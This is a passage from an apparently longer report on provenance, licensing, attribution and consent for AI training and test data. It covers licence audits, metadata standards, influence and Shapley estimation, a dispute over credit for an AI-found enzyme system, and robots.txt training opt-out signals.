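| Terms | The forum's rules on reuse at the time, and any opt-out signal |
| Changes | Each cut, translation or rewrite, and the person or program that made it |
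| Uses | The datasets and models that the answer went into |

Other lists are longer. Data Foundation's *Data Provenance in AI* (2025) includes who has owned the data and who can access it. Longpre and colleagues want a log of everyone who has written or corrected the record, which would help readers distinguish entries made at the time from later guesses.

A description of a dataset's contents is different from a record of its origin. "Two million questions and answers about diabetes, in English, averaging 120 words" may be accurate and help a developer decide whether to use the dataset, but it won't help anyone find the nurse. A licence label such as "MIT" gives only part of one field in the record, the terms, and it may not be valid. Someone who copied the answers without permission can't give others rights to them by choosing a permissive licence.

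### From the forum to the model

The first step is crawling. Common Crawl keeps each page's address, the time of copying and the raw page, and little else. The nurse's username and the date of her answer are probably still in the raw page. The forum's terms are usually on a different page, so they aren't stored with her answer, though someone could look for an archived copy later. If she corrects a mistake the next day, the crawler's copy still contains the old advice.

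Next, the developer's software extracts the main text from the pages, discards menus and advertisements, and rejects pages that look like spam. It often removes the username and date too, which leaves a paragraph about insulin, for example, with no named author. This loss is easy to repair if the software kept the page's address and crawl time, because anyone with the archive can use them to look up the raw page.

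Keeping that link takes little storage. FineWeb, a large public collection of filtered web text, has up to 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and takes up 44 terabytes (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026, *Tracing the Data Trail*). If its documents average 600 tokens, there are about 25 billion of them. A 16-byte identifier for each would add 400 gigabytes, about 1% of the collection's size.

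A model may then translate the answer into German or rewrite it in the style of a textbook. A search for the nurse's sentences won't find the new version, which may also contain facts from the model's own training. Hohensinner and colleagues warn that training on such text adds a second layer of unknown sources. An identifier attached to the rewritten text would still lead back to the nurse, but not to the source of anything the model added. Without the identifier, software can search for text with a similar meaning, but advice about insulin appears on thousands of pages, and similarity can't prove which one the model rewrote.

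In the fourth step, mixing, a compiler combines the rewritten answers with hundreds of other datasets and often puts one licence on the whole collection. The new label omits the nurse's terms. People can sometimes recover them by tracing each dataset back to its publisher, but this is slow.

Training causes the most complete loss of provenance, because a model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, contain no links to the documents that shaped them. A developer can keep a list of the files it used in each training run, but if it doesn't, nobody can rebuild that list from the finished model. Membership inference may help show that the model learned from the nurse's answer, but only if the person checking already has the answer.

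### What experts could recover by hand

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular collections and showed how much slow tracing can achieve. Developers use these datasets after pretraining to teach models to follow instructions.

For each dataset, they gathered every licence listed on GitHub, Hugging Face and other sites. They then looked for one that the dataset's creators had applied to the data itself, because a licence in a software project may cover only the code. They noted whether the licence allowed commercial use, required credit, or required anything derived from the data to carry the same terms. If a dataset had several licences, they used the strictest.

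Before this work, more than 72% of the datasets had no licence specified on the hosting sites. Afterwards, 30% had none. In 66% of the cases analysed, the licence listed on Hugging Face was in a different use category from the one the experts found, and it was often more permissive. The journal version, *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and Chen, 2024), reports omission rates above 70% and error rates above 50%.

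If the authors never chose a licence, reading more web pages can't fix the remaining 30%, and somebody would have to ask them. The study also took the authors' own statements as its standard. Mahari and colleagues point out that most developers seem to assume they own the datasets they compile, but they may not own material taken from elsewhere. In the nurse's case, their method could identify the forum and the compiler's licence, but it couldn't establish whether the compiler had any right to license her words.

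### How far licences travel

A larger audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, February 2026), followed licences through 124,278 chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application that uses the model. Only 7.1% of the 1.9 million Hugging Face models it started with had named training datasets, so the audit could not cover most of them.

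The audit concentrated on three popular licences: MIT, Apache-2.0 and BSD-3-Clause. All three let people reuse and sell a work if they pass on the full licence text and the notice naming the copyright holder. The researchers used software to look for both in each project's files.

| Found in the files | Datasets (1,015) | Models (4,077) | Applications (16,408) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full licence text | 3.5% | 4.2% | 91.9% |
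| Copyright notice | 3.0% | 4.8% | 76.4% |
| Both | 2.3% | 3.2% | 74.2% |

Big companies did no better. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 of the most followed organisations on Hugging Face, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, seven had both documents.

Jewitt and colleagues then took the few datasets and models that had both and checked whether the copyright notice reached the next stage. It did in 16 of 58 links from a dataset to a model (27.6%) and in 121 of 2,104 links from a model to an application (5.8%). Yet 12 of the 27 applications whose dataset and model both had complete documents kept both notices. Careful developers may tend to build on one another's work, though 27 cases are too few to tell.

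A missing notice isn't always a breach of the licence. It is unsettled whether a model counts as a copy of its training data, and the researchers don't claim that a dataset's licence binds the model. The duty to keep notices is clearer when someone distributes an application that includes a model. In any case, the notice would name whoever compiled the dataset, not the nurse.

The gap between datasets and applications probably arises because programmers on GitHub are used to putting a licence file in every project, while people on Hugging Face usually declare the licence on the page that describes the dataset. Hugging Face could fix part of the problem by adding the standard text whenever someone declares an MIT licence, but the uploader would still have to supply the copyright holder's name.

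Licence labels survive more often than notices, but mostly when the licence is permissive. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that permissive labels survived from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, while labels for every type of licence with stricter obligations survived in less than 7%. Most open-source AI projects use permissive licences anyway, so an application's label would often match a permissive dataset's even if nobody had checked the dataset's terms.

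### Datasheets and Croissant

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared the existing sources of information about data and found that each lacked something important. Common Crawl was accurate and covered much of the web, but gave little detail. Hugging Face covered a huge number of datasets, but its descriptions were uneven and often wrong because users supplied them. The Data Provenance Initiative's records were detailed and accurate, but covered few datasets because experts had to do the work.

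They wanted a standard that would work for text, images, video and sound and could adapt to new laws. People should be able to check the entries, and software should be able to search and combine them. Credit for the original sources should stay with the data each time it is repackaged, and this requirement would matter most to the nurse.

Datasheets, one of the best-known forms of dataset documentation, are written for people to read. A dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, what it is suitable for, and who will maintain it. A good datasheet can explain an awkward decision, which a tick-box can't. But a developer combining 500 datasets would have to read 500 datasheets, because software can't easily work out from them which restrictions apply to the mixture.

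Croissant records the same sort of information in a format that software can read. A Croissant file has standard fields for the dataset's name, licence and creators, its files, and the structure of the data inside them. Hugging Face, Kaggle and other hosting sites generate much of this automatically. An extension called Responsible AI (RAI) covers details such as how the creators collected the data, who labelled it and what biases it may have.

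Computers are good at describing a dataset's contents, but a person still has to supply much of its provenance. *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that creates Croissant files without sending the data to anyone else. The program processed each of two full versions of MIMIC-IV, a hospital database, in less than 33 seconds. It listed the files, worked out what type of data each column held, and calculated a checksum for each file, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. But the user has to type in the licence and the creators, because software can't safely infer them from the data.

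AI could perhaps fill in the rest from the research papers that introduce datasets. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 602 papers, most of them about popular datasets. Volunteers checked the results for 102 of them. All 102 papers named the dataset's creators, but only 24% stated a licence and 26% the period of collection. Some of the missing licences may be on the datasets' web pages, which the study didn't count. The AI systems were still far from reliable on questions whose answers were scattered through a paper. Better models should improve at that, but they still won't be able to extract a date that isn't in the paper.

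Several things Longpre and colleagues wanted now exist. A Croissant file can link a dataset to its parent datasets and record who or what carried out each step in producing it. SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX, two formats for listing the components of software, can represent the whole chain from dataset to application. But *Don't Trust the Label* points out that nothing fills them in automatically. The bigger problem now is a lack of people with the knowledge and a reason to complete them.

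### A conference that requires records

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, can give researchers a reason to keep careful records, because it can reject their papers. Since 2021 it has had a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, now called Evaluations and Datasets. This makes it a good place to check Vincent's third premise, that careful records will spread from tests to training data.

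In 2025 the track made Croissant files compulsory but left the RAI fields optional. Authors submitted 1,995 papers that year. NeurIPS reports that licence information was missing in 11.9% of cases in the first round, and that very few authors used the RAI fields. Both sets of fields were in the same format, but authors mostly completed only the compulsory ones. The requirement may not explain the whole difference, because hosting sites generated the compulsory fields while authors had to add the optional ones.

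The track's chairs made a minimum set of RAI fields compulsory in 2026, as Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*. Under NeurIPS's current rules, authors of a dataset have to provide:

- a licence;
- the address of every dataset from which they derived theirs;
- an account of how they collected, processed and labelled the data, including the people, programs and platforms involved;
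- a statement of whether any of the data is synthetic;
- the dataset's limitations, biases, intended uses, possible social effects and any sensitive personal information.

NeurIPS may reject submissions that leave out the responsible AI (RAI) answers. Authors who used crowdworkers should also describe how they paid them, according to the guidance in NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*. Under these rules, OpenAI would have to disclose more about the origins of a benchmark like HealthBench than it did in its announcements.

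The rules would help less with the nurse's answer. Researchers who built a test from an existing collection of forum posts would have to link to the collection, and the guidance encourages them to give its licence and explain how they complied with it. They wouldn't have to name the people who wrote the posts or ask their permission. If the collection's compiler had lost the forum's terms, the researchers could complete every field honestly and still pass the mistake on.

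The conference also doesn't check most of the answers. Its software tests whether a file is valid, sufficiently complete and linked to data that others can load. Reviewers can look for errors, but 11% of the 155 who answered a survey in 2025 had not looked at the datasets directly. A signature on the file would show who was responsible for it but wouldn't show whether the entries were true. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) criticises the conference's earlier rules for concentrating on description and giving reviewers too little help judging a dataset's quality.

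There is some evidence that the track's authors document their work better than others do. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compared 232 of the track's dataset papers from 2021 to 2023 with papers in data journals, and found that 61% of the conference papers explained how the authors validated their labels, compared with 30% of the journal papers. The rules may not have caused the difference, because the conference attracts machine-learning researchers, who may care more about labels than scientists publishing other kinds of data. NeurIPS published its findings on the 2025 rules in December 2025, so comparable figures on the 2026 requirement may appear soon.

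The rules apply to training datasets as well as tests, so reviewers and authors now use the same form for both. This gives the third premise some support. But the track has accepted both kinds of dataset from the beginning, so the practice did not spread from one to the other. The practice also needed a gatekeeper who could reject submissions.

There is little sign that the practice has reached the training data of commercial models, which companies can sell without submitting that data to a conference. Nineteen companies, including IBM, Walmart and Pfizer, helped create a separate provenance standard through an industry group, the Data & Trust Alliance, so some businesses evidently want to know where their data comes from. But agreeing on a standard doesn't mean that companies publish provenance records for the text used to train chatbots. Developers could now use the Croissant Baker program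 to create the files without uploading any data, which removes one excuse for not creating them.

### Whether the tests themselves are in order

Tests should have sound records of origin if they are to set an example for training data. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports that it is often hard to establish who made a benchmark, when and how, and that benchmarks raise the same questions about copyright and consent as training data. The Data Provenance Initiative left out datasets related to well-known benchmarks such as MMLU and BIG-bench, so its findings can't be used to determine how common the problem is.

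Many popular tests have a stated licence. *System-Prompt Anchoring with Cross-Attention Layers* (2026) lists the licences of the tests it used. MMLU (a broad test of knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems) have MIT licences, but the paper found no licence for SysBench, which tests how well models follow instructions from the companies that deploy them. *Safety-Flag* (2026) combines seven content moderation tests. Six have stated terms, though one allows only non-commercial use and another requires a research agreement. The seventh, ToxiChat, is derived from Reddit and has no specified licence.

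A dataset's stated licence may cover only the code. MMLU is labelled with the MIT licence, which MIT wrote for software, and the label comes from the project's GitHub page. The Data Provenance Initiative's experts would have accepted such a licence only if the page linked it to the data as well as the code.

*Safety-Flag* shows one way later researchers can avoid losing more of the record of origin. It publishes the identifiers of the items it used, its own labels and the models' outputs, but not the original texts, which users get from the original benchmarks under the original terms. This preserves the link to the source, but users can't get the texts this way if the original disappears.

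Bohacek and Vilanova Echavarri (2025), in *Compliance Rating Scheme*, propose grading datasets from A to G, with software to help. A dataset starts at G and moves up one grade for each of six criteria it meets:

1. The authors explain how they gathered and processed the data in enough detail for others to repeat the work.
2. The dataset respects the licence and permitted uses of every item in it.
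3. It flags items whose terms are unclear.
4. People can have their work removed if they hadn't agreed to its inclusion.
5. A log records every change.
6. Each item carries a note of the dataset it is in and how long the dataset will keep it.

MS COCO, a collection of more than 300,000 images from the photo-sharing site Flickr that researchers use for training and testing, got an F. It met only the first criterion, and it used some photographs in ways their licences didn't allow. A set of dance videos from TikTok got a G. The best of the four datasets got a B, and its creators had the agreement of the people shown.

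Letter grades are easy to understand, but these can mislead because all six criteria count equally. A dataset that broke the licences of thousands of photographs could still get a B if it met the other five criteria. The scheme also relies on provenance information attached to each file, which most images online still lack. Its software handles images, video and audio but not text, so it could not grade a collection of forum answers.

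## Attribution: crediting people and measuring their influence

Vincent's fifth premise is that records will give people like the physician whose chapter a crawler copied credit and a say. Whether records bring credit depends partly on what counts as credit, because people who work on AI use "attribution" to mean four different things.

### Four kinds of attribution

| Kind | Example for the physician's chapter | What it leaves out |
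|---|---|---|
| Naming contributors | The developer thanks her on a public list of authors | Which answers drew on the chapter, and how much it mattered |
| Keeping a licence's notice | The publisher's copyright line stays with the dataset | Her name, if the publisher holds the copyright |
| Citing a source | The chatbot puts a link to the chapter beside its advice on seizures | Anything the model learned in training and didn't look up |
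| Influence estimation | The developer calculates that document 48,112,907 made the model better at questions about seizures | Who wrote document 48,112,907 |

Having one of these doesn't provide the others. Suppose the chatbot learned about magnesium sulfate from the chapter during training. When a user asks for a source, it searches the web and cites a hospital leaflet that gives the same advice, instead of the chapter. A rival chatbot that never trained on the chapter might find it online and cite it. Licence notices are the least dependable of the four, since most disappear long before anyone builds an application.

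Payment doesn't guarantee credit. Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026) point out in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* that the recent deals between record companies and makers of music generators don't show that musicians agreed or got a fair share. The tutorial treats attribution as a separate question with its own methods.

Citations are the form of attribution that users see most often. They usually come from retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, warn that the answer may still misrepresent the document it cites, and that a satisfied reader may never click the link. The document's author can't tell when either happens.

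With a log, the physician could at least find out that a chatbot had used her work. Panchigar, Rush and Canabarro (2026), in *Sovereign Context Protocol*, propose a system that records who retrieved each item, when and on what terms, and doesn't supply the item if it can't write the record. The logs would also be used to calculate each author's share of the revenue, based on the number of retrievals, the type of request and the amount of text supplied. If all requests were of the same type and the physician's work made up 20,000 of the 100,000 bytes supplied in a month, she would get a fifth of the revenue.

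This is much simpler than estimating influence, but it rewards long documents over useful ones and can't log text that a crawler copied years ago. Panchigar and colleagues tested their software's speed on a made-up collection of about 120 items by ten creators.

### Leaving out one document

Estimating influence starts with a simple comparison. Let *D* be the training data and *U*(*D*) the usefulness of a model trained on it, measured by, say, its score on a test. The leave-one-out value of document *i* is

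*U*(*D*) − *U*(*D* without *i*).

Suppose a chatbot gets 820 of 1,000 obstetrics questions right. The developer retrains it from scratch without the physician's chapter, and it gets 819. The chapter's leave-one-out value appears to be one question.

The result depends on the test, since the same chapter would probably add nothing to a model's score on a programming exam. Attribution therefore depends directly on evaluation, because estimating how much a profession's writing helped a model requires some measure of how well the model does that profession's work. Mercor's survey of occupations showed that most professions have no such public test.

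Retraining is also hopelessly expensive. A collection the size of FineWeb might contain 25 billion documents, so the developer would have to train 25 billion models to value them all. Even one document is hard to value, because training involves chance. Two models that learn from the same documents in a different order will get slightly different scores. Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of five questions, and the chapter's true value is a tenth of a question. With *r* models trained on each version of the data, the standard error of the difference is

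5 × √(2/*r*).

To bring that down to 0.05, half the size of the effect, the developer would need 20,000 models trained with the chapter and 20,000 without it. The one-question difference in the example could easily have been luck.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate, without retraining, how removing a document from the training data would change a model. They use gradients, which measure how a small change to each of the model's parameters would affect its prediction error on a piece of text. If the changes that make a chapter easier to predict also make a correct answer about seizures more likely, the chapter probably helped the model give that answer.

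For a collection of *n* documents, the estimated rise in the penalty on answer *q* after removing document *i* is

*g*_q^T *H*⁻¹ *g*_i / *n*,

where *g*_i and *g*_q are the gradients for the document and the answer. *H* is a table of numbers describing how sharply the average penalty on the training data curves as the parameters change. Sharp curvature means that the rest of the data holds the parameters firmly in place, so losing one document moves them less. In a toy model with one parameter, gradients of 2 and 3, a curvature of 4 and 1,000 documents, removing the document would raise the penalty by (3 × 2)/(4 × 1,000) = 0.0015. A negative result would mean that the document had made the answer less likely.

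For a model with 8 billion parameters, *H* contains 64 quintillion numbers, far too many to store, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training ended at a point where no small adjustment would reduce the average penalty, but developers of large models often stop earlier. The calculation also requires the model's parameters and training documents, which for most commercial models only the developer has.

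In 2023 a team at Anthropic nevertheless applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In the larger models, the most influential passages tended to share ideas with the answer, not only wording. But estimated influence fell almost to zero when the key phrases came in the opposite order from the answer. For example, a passage that named a drug before a condition might get no credit for an answer that named the condition first.

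A Google team reported in 2024 that the passages that most influenced an 8-billion-parameter model's factual answers often did not state the relevant fact. An ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that did. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use influence estimates to choose citations. If a chatbot tells a reader that magnesium sulfate lowers the risk of seizures, the reader wants a page that states this, but the estimate may point to a page about a different drug, from which the model learned how such sentences are usually worded.

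Wührl and colleagues conclude that these methods are still difficult to use on large models, and cite doubts about what the estimates reflect. They also describe a design that avoids some of the difficulty. Each data owner trains a separate part of the model on its own data, and a router selects which parts to use for each answer. If the router often selected the part trained on a medical publisher's books, that would be some evidence of the publisher's contribution, but it would not show which of the publisher's authors had contributed.

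### One chapter and a whole profession

Medical facts appear in many places, so leave-one-out values can badly understate what authors contribute together. Suppose a chatbot answers 400 questions correctly without either of two obstetrics textbooks, 600 with only one of them and 620 with both. Removing one book lowers the score by only 20, because the other covers nearly the same material. The two leave-one-out values add up to 40, although the books together raised the score by 220.

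Shapley values, which come from game theory, correct for this. They average what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could arrive. Each textbook adds 200 questions if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is

(200 + 20)/2 = 110.

The two values now add up to the full 220.

The same thing happens on a much larger scale with a profession. In an invented example, a chatbot's training data includes 200,000 documents by obstetricians, and the chatbot answers 820 of 1,000 questions correctly. Without any of those documents it would answer 550 correctly, so together they add 270 correct answers. But almost everything in any one of them also appears in hundreds of other documents, and removing an average document lowers the score by 0.0001 of a question.

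- Sum of the leave-one-out values: 200,000 × 0.0001 = 20 questions
- Average Shapley value: 270/200,000 = 0.00135 of a question

A developer that paid each obstetrician only for what her document added on its own would pay for an improvement of 20 questions and get one of 270. Obstetricians therefore have good reason to negotiate together, but this would be hard. If half of them withdrew their work, the other half would still cover nearly everything, and the chatbot might still answer 810 questions correctly. A guild could use such estimates to find out how many authors it needed for a developer to notice their absence.

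Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a model for every possible combination of contributors, which is 1,024 models for ten publishers and more than a billion for thirty. Researchers can reduce the work by sampling combinations, but they still have to train many models or approximate the results. Shapley values can also reward copying. If the second textbook were a pirated edition of the first, it would still get half the credit, because the calculation depends only on how each book affects the score. Someone with good provenance records would have to identify the copy and exclude it.

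### Matching answers to training text

Searching for similar text is easier than calculating influence. OLMoTrace, the Allen Institute for AI's tool for its open OLMo models, finds long, unusual phrases in a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data, and shows the user the documents that contain them. It takes seconds, even though the training data runs to trillions of words.

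A match between a model's output and a training document doesn't prove that the model used that document to produce the output. The same phrase may appear in hundreds of other documents, or the model may have put the words together by itself. Wührl and colleagues knew of only one proposed tool that shows similar training text alongside a model's output, and it could find only exact matches. Programmers might want such a tool to recognise an algorithm written in different code, and novelists might want it to recognise a plot.

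Such tools also depend on open training data, so an outsider can't build one for a chatbot whose developer keeps that data secret.

### Deciding what attribution is for

Since the methods give different results, somebody has to choose among them. Wührl and colleagues think the people affected should negotiate that choice for each type of use. They propose three steps:

1. Identify the use and everyone with a stake in it, including the makers of the data, publishers, AI companies and users.
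2. Agree on what attribution should achieve, such as payment, reputation or easier fact-checking.
3. Decide what to attribute, by which criterion, and which sources to show first.

The criterion in the third step could be similarity to the answer, causal influence on the model, or whether a developer used the work at all. An academic might let a chatbot use her papers for free as long as it cites them. A novelist might not care about citations but want a fee whenever a developer trains on her books, and evidence that the developer used them would be enough for that. Use is also the easiest criterion to apply, if the developer has kept the records and will share them.

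They suggest ranking similar sources by giving priority to rare material, then to the oldest source. Without the second rule, people could earn credit by posting copies of other people's work. If too many candidates remain, the system should pick at random, so that nobody can buy the top place. These rules need each document's date and author, which developers' software tends to strip out.

Their most important claim is that better measurement won't by itself give the makers of data more power. They write that reliable estimates of value could make bargaining easier but "would not directly address underlying power asymmetries". If a developer can take the obstetricians' work without a licence, proof that it was worth 270 questions doesn't oblige the developer to pay. They expect change to come from regulation, antitrust enforcement and collective action, as it did with labour rights.

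Their main example is ProRata's deal with an organisation representing 99% of Danish news publishers. ProRata runs a search service that answers questions using news articles. It retrieves the articles, credits them and lets publishers control which ones it uses. According to its website, it offers partners half of the revenue, but the terms of the Danish deal are secret. The publishers reached an acceptable arrangement without anyone calculating a Shapley value. However, they could bargain by threatening to withhold future articles, while the physician can't withhold a chapter that developers already have. It is also largely unclear what individual journalists receive from the deal.

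The claim seems right, but measurement can still affect who wins. A guild that knew its members' collective value could refuse a low offer with more confidence. A developer could use the same methods to justify low offers, especially if it chose the test and valued every document separately. Obstetricians would therefore need their own experts or an independent auditor to check the calculation.

### Credit for writing test questions

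Naming people is much easier when a project asks them for new work. Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and the data firm Scale AI released in 2025, is a set of 2,500 very hard questions on subjects from classics to chemistry. Its organisers offered co-authorship of the paper to anyone whose questions they accepted, and nearly 1,000 people contributed. They also offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

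The public dataset lists the author's name beside each question, so contributors can show which ones they wrote. HealthBench's data identifies its physicians only by codes. Academics may have cared more about authorship than the physicians did, since publications help their careers. Offering authorship also costs the organisers almost nothing, whereas paying 1,000 experts for several hours each would have been expensive.

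This is good evidence that demand for tests can lead organisers to credit people publicly, at least when they need scarce knowledge from people who want their names on a paper. The credit went to people who wrote questions, but not to those whose textbooks they had learned from. A list of 1,000 authors also shows little about how much each person contributed, so the names beside the questions are more informative. Authorship doesn't give contributors a say in what developers do with their questions after publication, either.

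### The dispute over a CRISPR-like discovery

Deciding who deserves credit is much harder when nobody outside the company can tell whether a model drew on someone's work. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its model had found a new enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 copies of Claude had spent 21 hours searching a huge DNA database. In viruses that infect bacteria, they found a known type of enzyme beside a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool, but nobody yet knows what the new system does.

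Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published this work but had shared some of it with Claude while writing code and drafting manuscripts. He worried that Anthropic had used the information to train later models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026).

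Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that Claude was not trained on user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that in October Mestre called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" as his. He did not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work and said he couldn't prove that it had. He thought it more plausible that the search relied on much more existing knowledge and human guidance than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

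The dispute involves four separate questions, and a training record would help with only some of them.

| Question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Were the team's conversations in the model's training data? | A complete training record that an outsider had checked |
| If so, did they help Claude find the system? | An influence estimate, or a search by a model trained without them |
| How much did Anthropic's scientists guide the search? | The instructions they gave and the full logs of the search |
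| Who noticed the repeats first? | Dated drafts and analyses from both teams |

If a complete and accurate record of every stage of training did not include the conversations, the model could not have learned from them directly. That would answer Mestre's original concern. The model could still have learned their content indirectly, for example from a conference talk or a colleague's post that a crawler had copied. The record also would not show whether human guidance played a part.

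Finding the conversations in the record would not prove that they had helped, because other scientists had already described the enzyme in published papers. In principle, Anthropic could train the model again without the conversations and repeat the search many times, since a search by 950 agents would go differently each time. An influence estimate would take less computing, but an estimate for a few conversations among trillions of words would be weak evidence in a dispute about scientific credit.

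Anthropic has better records of the search itself. In the company's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues say that the logs show Claude recognising the repeats as it read the DNA. They trace this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated sequences. This is good evidence that Claude could have spotted the pattern without having read about it, but weaker evidence about why it considered these enzymes worth a closer look. Bot Mutiny adds that, according to the report, the search ran without human intervention, but the scientists directed the analysis that followed.

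Anthropic had a reason to keep the logs and write about them because they support its claim about what Claude can do. It has no similar reason to publish a list of training files.

Mestre may not need a training record to get some credit. According to Recul, Mestre kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems on his Claude account, so the dates of those conversations could help show what he knew and when. If the dates support him, Anthropic could acknowledge his team's independent work without conceding that Claude had learned from it, as scientists often do when two groups find the same thing. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that Mestre has decided to stop using Claude.

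## Consent: permission to train and permission to test

A developer can credit the physician years after a model has learned from her chapter, but by then it is too late to get her consent. In his fifth premise, Vincent also expects records to give people like her a say. A record can prove that she agreed only if somebody asked her first and she was able to refuse.

### What counts as agreement

European data protection law sets conditions for consent. People must agree freely, for a specific purpose, and with enough information to understand it. They must also be able to withdraw as easily as they agreed. The law covers personal data rather than textbook chapters, but the conditions make sense for both. In the physician's case they would mean:

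- Informed: she knows which company will use the chapter, for what kind of model, and what the model will do.
- Specific: she can agree to training and refuse testing, or the reverse.
- Free: she can refuse without losing something unrelated, such as her place in search results.
- Revocable: she can change her mind later, and the developer then has to act on it.

Developers often rely on weaker forms of agreement.

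| | Informed | Specific | Free | Revocable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her publisher sells a licence | Only if the publisher tells her | The contract may list uses, but she didn't choose them | Only if the publisher lets her decline | Usually only by the publisher |
| She accepts a website's terms of service | Rarely, since few people read them | One click usually covers everything | Only if she can do without the site | She can close her account, but copies may remain |
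| She fails to opt out | No | No | She may not know she has a choice | She can opt out of later crawls |

An author who signed over her copyright in 2009 could not have had a chatbot in mind. A share of the licence fee on her royalty statement would not mean she had agreed to AI training.

Some publishers ask authors for consent before licensing their work for AI. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 each for a three-year AI licence to their books and let them decline. The same year, academic authors complained that Taylor & Francis had licensed their work to Microsoft without telling them.

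The chapter's case histories also involve patients. A patient who let the physician describe her seizure in a textbook agreed to help students learn, and neither the physician nor the publisher can consent to any other use on her behalf.

Testing and training need separate permission because they have different consequences. A hospital could give a chatbot one of the physician's cases, score the reply and delete everything, leaving the model unchanged. Publishing the case in a benchmark would let any crawler copy it. A good consent form would therefore ask separately about training, private testing and publication.

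### Signals for crawlers

Developers look for opt-out signals instead of asking the owners of millions of websites one by one. These signals are mostly in robots.txt, a file that websites have used since the 1990s to list the pages crawlers should not visit. To keep out OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, the physician's publisher adds an entry that names it and disallows every page. The publisher needs another entry for each company's crawler and has to add more as new crawlers appear.

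These signals can have legal force in Europe. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, explains that European copyright law lets anyone mine lawfully accessible text unless the rights holder has reserved that use in a machine-readable way. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect such reservations.

Robots.txt controls where a crawler may go but not what its owner may do with the text afterwards. *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies* (Keller, 2026) surveys several groups' competing systems for filling that gap. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group in January 2025 to agree on a common vocabulary. The group made a last call for comments that September, and the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) reports that the response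 was not what it had expected. According to slides from a later IETF meeting, the last call failed and the group had asked to move its target from August 2025 to August 2026.

It missed that date as well. Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, published a draft on 19 August that still did not reflect a consensus. It had two categories, AI training and search. The next version, in September, added a third, as 日高 (2026) describes in *「検索はOK、学習はNG」をrobots.txtに書く草案*:

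- `train-ai` means changing a generative model's parameters.
- `ai-use` means giving the text to a generative model when the user hasn't supplied it directly.
- `search` means using the text in a service whose main purpose is to direct people to the original.

With these labels, the publisher could refuse training and still let chatbots look up the chapter and cite it. But the publisher could not use them to allow testing while refusing training, because no category covers testing. Allowing `ai-use` might permit some automated tests, but it would also let any chatbot draw on the chapter to answer patients. The category may not apply when a tester pastes one of the cases into a chatbot, because the tester is then the user.

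The publisher also cannot use the labels to set a fee or require credit, though Keller and Thomson leave room for later extensions that add conditions. Their August draft lets contracts override signals. A publisher could therefore refuse training on its website while selling training licences privately, and the signal would not show what the author wanted.

The charter of the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* working group puts technical enforcement and the auditing of AI training out of scope, so auditors will get little help from the group.

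### The shared opt-out of October 2026

While the working group argued, an engineer at Anthropic proposed something simpler. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, suggests an ordinary robots.txt entry that names a use instead of a crawler. For example, if the physician agreed to training and the publisher's other authors did not, the publisher could write:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
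Disallow: /
Allow: /obstetrics/chapter-12/
```

The most specific matching path takes priority, so only chapter 12 is available for training. A publisher could use this to record each author's decision if it asked the authors and gave each chapter its own address.

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced support for the AI training opt-out on 30 October. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027 and Google in early 2027. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* promises support "in the coming months" and calls the effort voluntary. Anthropic had begun work on it but gave no date. The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, but Cooper (2026) argues in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that adoption by four large companies could make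 it the standard in practice.

Cooper also points out that it offers no matching signal for search. Rijo reports that Google's training opt-out will also keep a site out of Gemini answers that cite web pages. A publisher therefore won't be able to use the opt-out to let Gemini cite the chapter but not train on it.

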